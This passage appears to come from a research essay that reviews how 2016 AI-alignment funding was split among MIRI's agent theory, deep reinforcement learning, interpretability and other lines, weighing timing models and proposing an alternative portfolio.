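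By the same reasoning, systems trained on text deserved less money. On the evidence of 2016, they had a 1–5% chance of coming first, which would have justified roughly $50,000–230,000 of that year's $4.66m. Two company researchers would have cost $600,000, so it was more realistic to fund a student or two in an existing language research group. Brain-like designs were in a similar position.

### People, timing and side effects

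The model treats money as if it turned directly into research. In August 2016 MIRI could name only eleven people for its two agendas. It raised $2.29m that year, against a budget of $1.75m. According to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update*, by the end of 2017 it could expand its research team quickly "if we can find suitable hires".

Researchers also could not do every kind of work equally well. Soares rated MIRI's 2016 progress on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He gave logical uncertainty 5, trust in successors 4, decision theory 3, value specification 2 and error tolerance 1. He had forecast 3 for each of the last two, which covered most of MIRI's machine-learning agenda. MIRI was judging its own work and the agenda was new, but the scores suggest we shouldn't assume that theorists who change subject stay as productive. If the field had to staff its machine-learning research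 with theorists who were half as productive there, u would in effect double to 0.2 and v would halve to 0.1. With p at 42.5%, theory's best share would rise from 53% to 67%.

Team size also limited how many approaches the field could fund. MIRI spent about $250,000 per research fellow, so four fellows cost $1m, or 21% of the field's technical spending in 2016. A theory group much smaller than that might not have lasted. In 2014 four fellows would have used up all of the field's money, which is the best excuse for that year's lack of variety, because splitting the money would have created two groups that might both have been too small to last.

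A funder also had to think about when AI would arrive. In a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the five decades after that. He multiplied three ratios, using the median of a few estimates by the institute's researchers:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
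- Work aimed at early arrival was 1.5 times as relevant, because people can see more clearly what will be needed.
- The late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total, so an extra hour on the early problem would add 10 times as much.

The product is 3.3, so early-AI work comes out about three times as valuable despite the lower probability. But individual estimates of the last ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, so the answer could easily change.

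That calculation assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's alternative model assumes that research attracts more research, so a 1% increase today leaves the total 1% larger from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has had so far. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much as the early one, so early-AI work is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as late-AI work. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and recommended a portfolio of separate efforts for the two scenarios rather than a single strategy meant to suit both.

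Leaving aside how likely early AI is, work for it is 15 times as valuable as work for later AI in one of these models and 3 times as valuable in the other. Christiano's guess of ten falls between the two. For the funder who gave early AI a 20% chance and deep learning a 42% chance overall, weighting the early cases by 3 raises the effective p to 53% and lowers theory's best share, with v at 0.2, from 53% to 39%. Weighting them by 15 raises the effective p to 70% and lowers theory's best share to 16%. This extra weight on early AI is one of the stronger reasons for favouring machine learning. Another is that theory did less to build the field, as Dewey had argued.

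Funders could also have kept money in reserve until they knew more about what AI would look like. If there is a 60% chance that AI will be built with deep learning, waiting for certainty makes each dollar at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as useful. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the delay destroys less than 40% of the money's value. It would probably destroy more if AI came soon, because researchers take years to train. Still, holding back $300,000 was better than spending it on someone unsuitable. Later work treats this trade-off in much more detail. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues for spending more now.

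Research that also makes AI more capable has harmful side effects, which weaken the case for it. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano aimed to fund work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, and expected to support topics or people outside mainstream machine learning. That rule counts most against deep reinforcement learning, but the concern also applied to theory. In 2017, MIRI kept some exploratory research private at least until late in the year because it was unsure whether the results would bring advanced AI closer.

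### A feasible portfolio for 2016

Donors could not have rearranged the whole $4.66m, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain decided how to spend about $1.6m of it. The portfolio below leaves that money where it was. It counts Google Brain's half post as interpretability, which is generous. All the ranges are judgements.

| Line | Spent in 2016 | Reasonable range | One possible portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
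| Formal agent theory | $1.86m | $1.2–2.3m | $1.50m |
| Deep reinforcement learning | $1.45m | $1.2–1.6m | $1.45m |
| Assistance games and learning values | $0.59m | $0.4–0.75m | $0.55m |
| Robustness | $0.58m | $0.2–0.45m | $0.30m |
| Interpretability | $0.15m | $0.3–0.6m | $0.45m |
| Collections of services | 0 | $0.1–0.3m | $0.20m |
| Systems trained on text | 0 | $0.05–0.2m | $0.12m |
| Brain-like designs | $0.04m | 0–$0.15m | $0.09m |
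| **Effective number of lines** | **3.5** | | **4.3** |

The two portfolios differ by about $0.7m, or 15% of the total. Spending on theory, deep reinforcement learning and assistance games was already within the range. Safety funders gave somewhat too much to robustness, though redirecting those grants to work on unfamiliar situations and cautious behaviour would have helped as much as cutting them. The shortfall was in interpretability and in the kinds of AI that none of the four lines covered.

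MIRI could have made up part of the difference without new money. It was moving three researchers to machine learning, at a cost of roughly $0.44m that year, and they could have worked on interpretability or systems with many parts instead of problems close to those that OpenAI and Google Brain were starting on. They may not have had the right skills, though, since only one of MIRI's staff had much practical experience of machine learning.

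### Was theory overweighted?

The case that theory got too much money is strongest if we assume that AI might come soon, that any advanced AI would share many techniques with deep learning, and that theory might well fail even if advanced AI did not share them. On those assumptions, theory's best share in 2016 was between 5% and 16%, not 40%. But four research fellows already cost 21%, so the field would have had to keep a larger team than was ideal or give up theory altogether. Even if the assumptions were right, the loss was moderate, because the actual split did as much good as the best one would have done with 86–94% of the money.

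This view was defensible in 2016, but it relied on machine-learning research remaining useful for AI designs that nobody had yet described. Christiano had given reasons to expect that, but he could not have shown it.

### Was basic understanding underfunded?

The opposing view is that the field lacked fundamental ideas, and that funding experiments on current systems could not make up for this. If u was 0.3 instead of 0.1, with p at 42.5% and v at 0.2, theory's best share for 2016 was about 70%. Richard Ngo has since defended a version of this view in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, where he called it a significant mistake that Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, pushed alignment researchers to express their ideas in machine learning terms. Those terms left no natural place even for giving an AI an instruction in plain language, because goals were supposed to come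 from a reward function.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Percy Liang, a machine-learning researcher, was already considering this problem in 2017. Ngo also granted that machine-learning researchers had made alignment researchers more precise.

In the comments on *What just happened?*, readers argued over whether theory can come before the machines it describes. One pointed out that steam engines were in use for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat. But Black was an experimenter who measured real substances, so his example supports basic research on existing neural networks at least as well as it supports a theory of ideal agents. In 2016 almost all the money for basic understanding went to MIRI's agenda, and very little went to studying how trained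 networks work. It is therefore much easier to defend the claim that the field neglected understanding than the claim that it should have given MIRI more.

### Did the shortage of people leave any choice?

A defender of the funders could object that a portfolio can contain only the researchers who exist. MIRI was the only substantial team in 2014. Later it had more money than it could immediately use, and even Yoshua Bengio could make good use of only $400,000 a year. The companies hired and paid the people they wanted.

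This explanation fits 2014 very well and 2015 fairly well, but is less convincing for the gaps that remained in 2016. Most applicants to the Future of Life Institute's competition had won nothing. Many of them may have had poor proposals or only a slight interest in safety, but a few hundred thousand dollars would have paid for several students to try something neglected. Krakovna thought the competition had made the field more varied, and mentioned a lottery among proposals that pass a quality test. A lottery would give unusual work a better chance against the kind that reviewers already know. It would not have produced an experienced team, because that takes years, so a funder who wanted one in 2016 should have begun paying for students in 2014.

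### The method and later events

Work published after 2017 can show whether the method identifies sensible research directions, though it cannot be held against the funders. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* observed that landmark safety research had to focus on specific designs and paradigms, and called for a broader range as the field matured. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued for treating advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent with goals. Both addressed gaps that the benchmark would have identified in 2016.

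The portfolio above would have done much worse at anticipating large language models. Any version of the proportional rule gives very little money to a line with a 1–5% chance of mattering, and $0.12m would not have prepared the field for these models. Interpretability would have helped more, because it applies to any trained network. The portfolio gives the two lines $0.57m together, almost four times what the field spent on them, and most of that money could have been justified without guessing that text would be so important.
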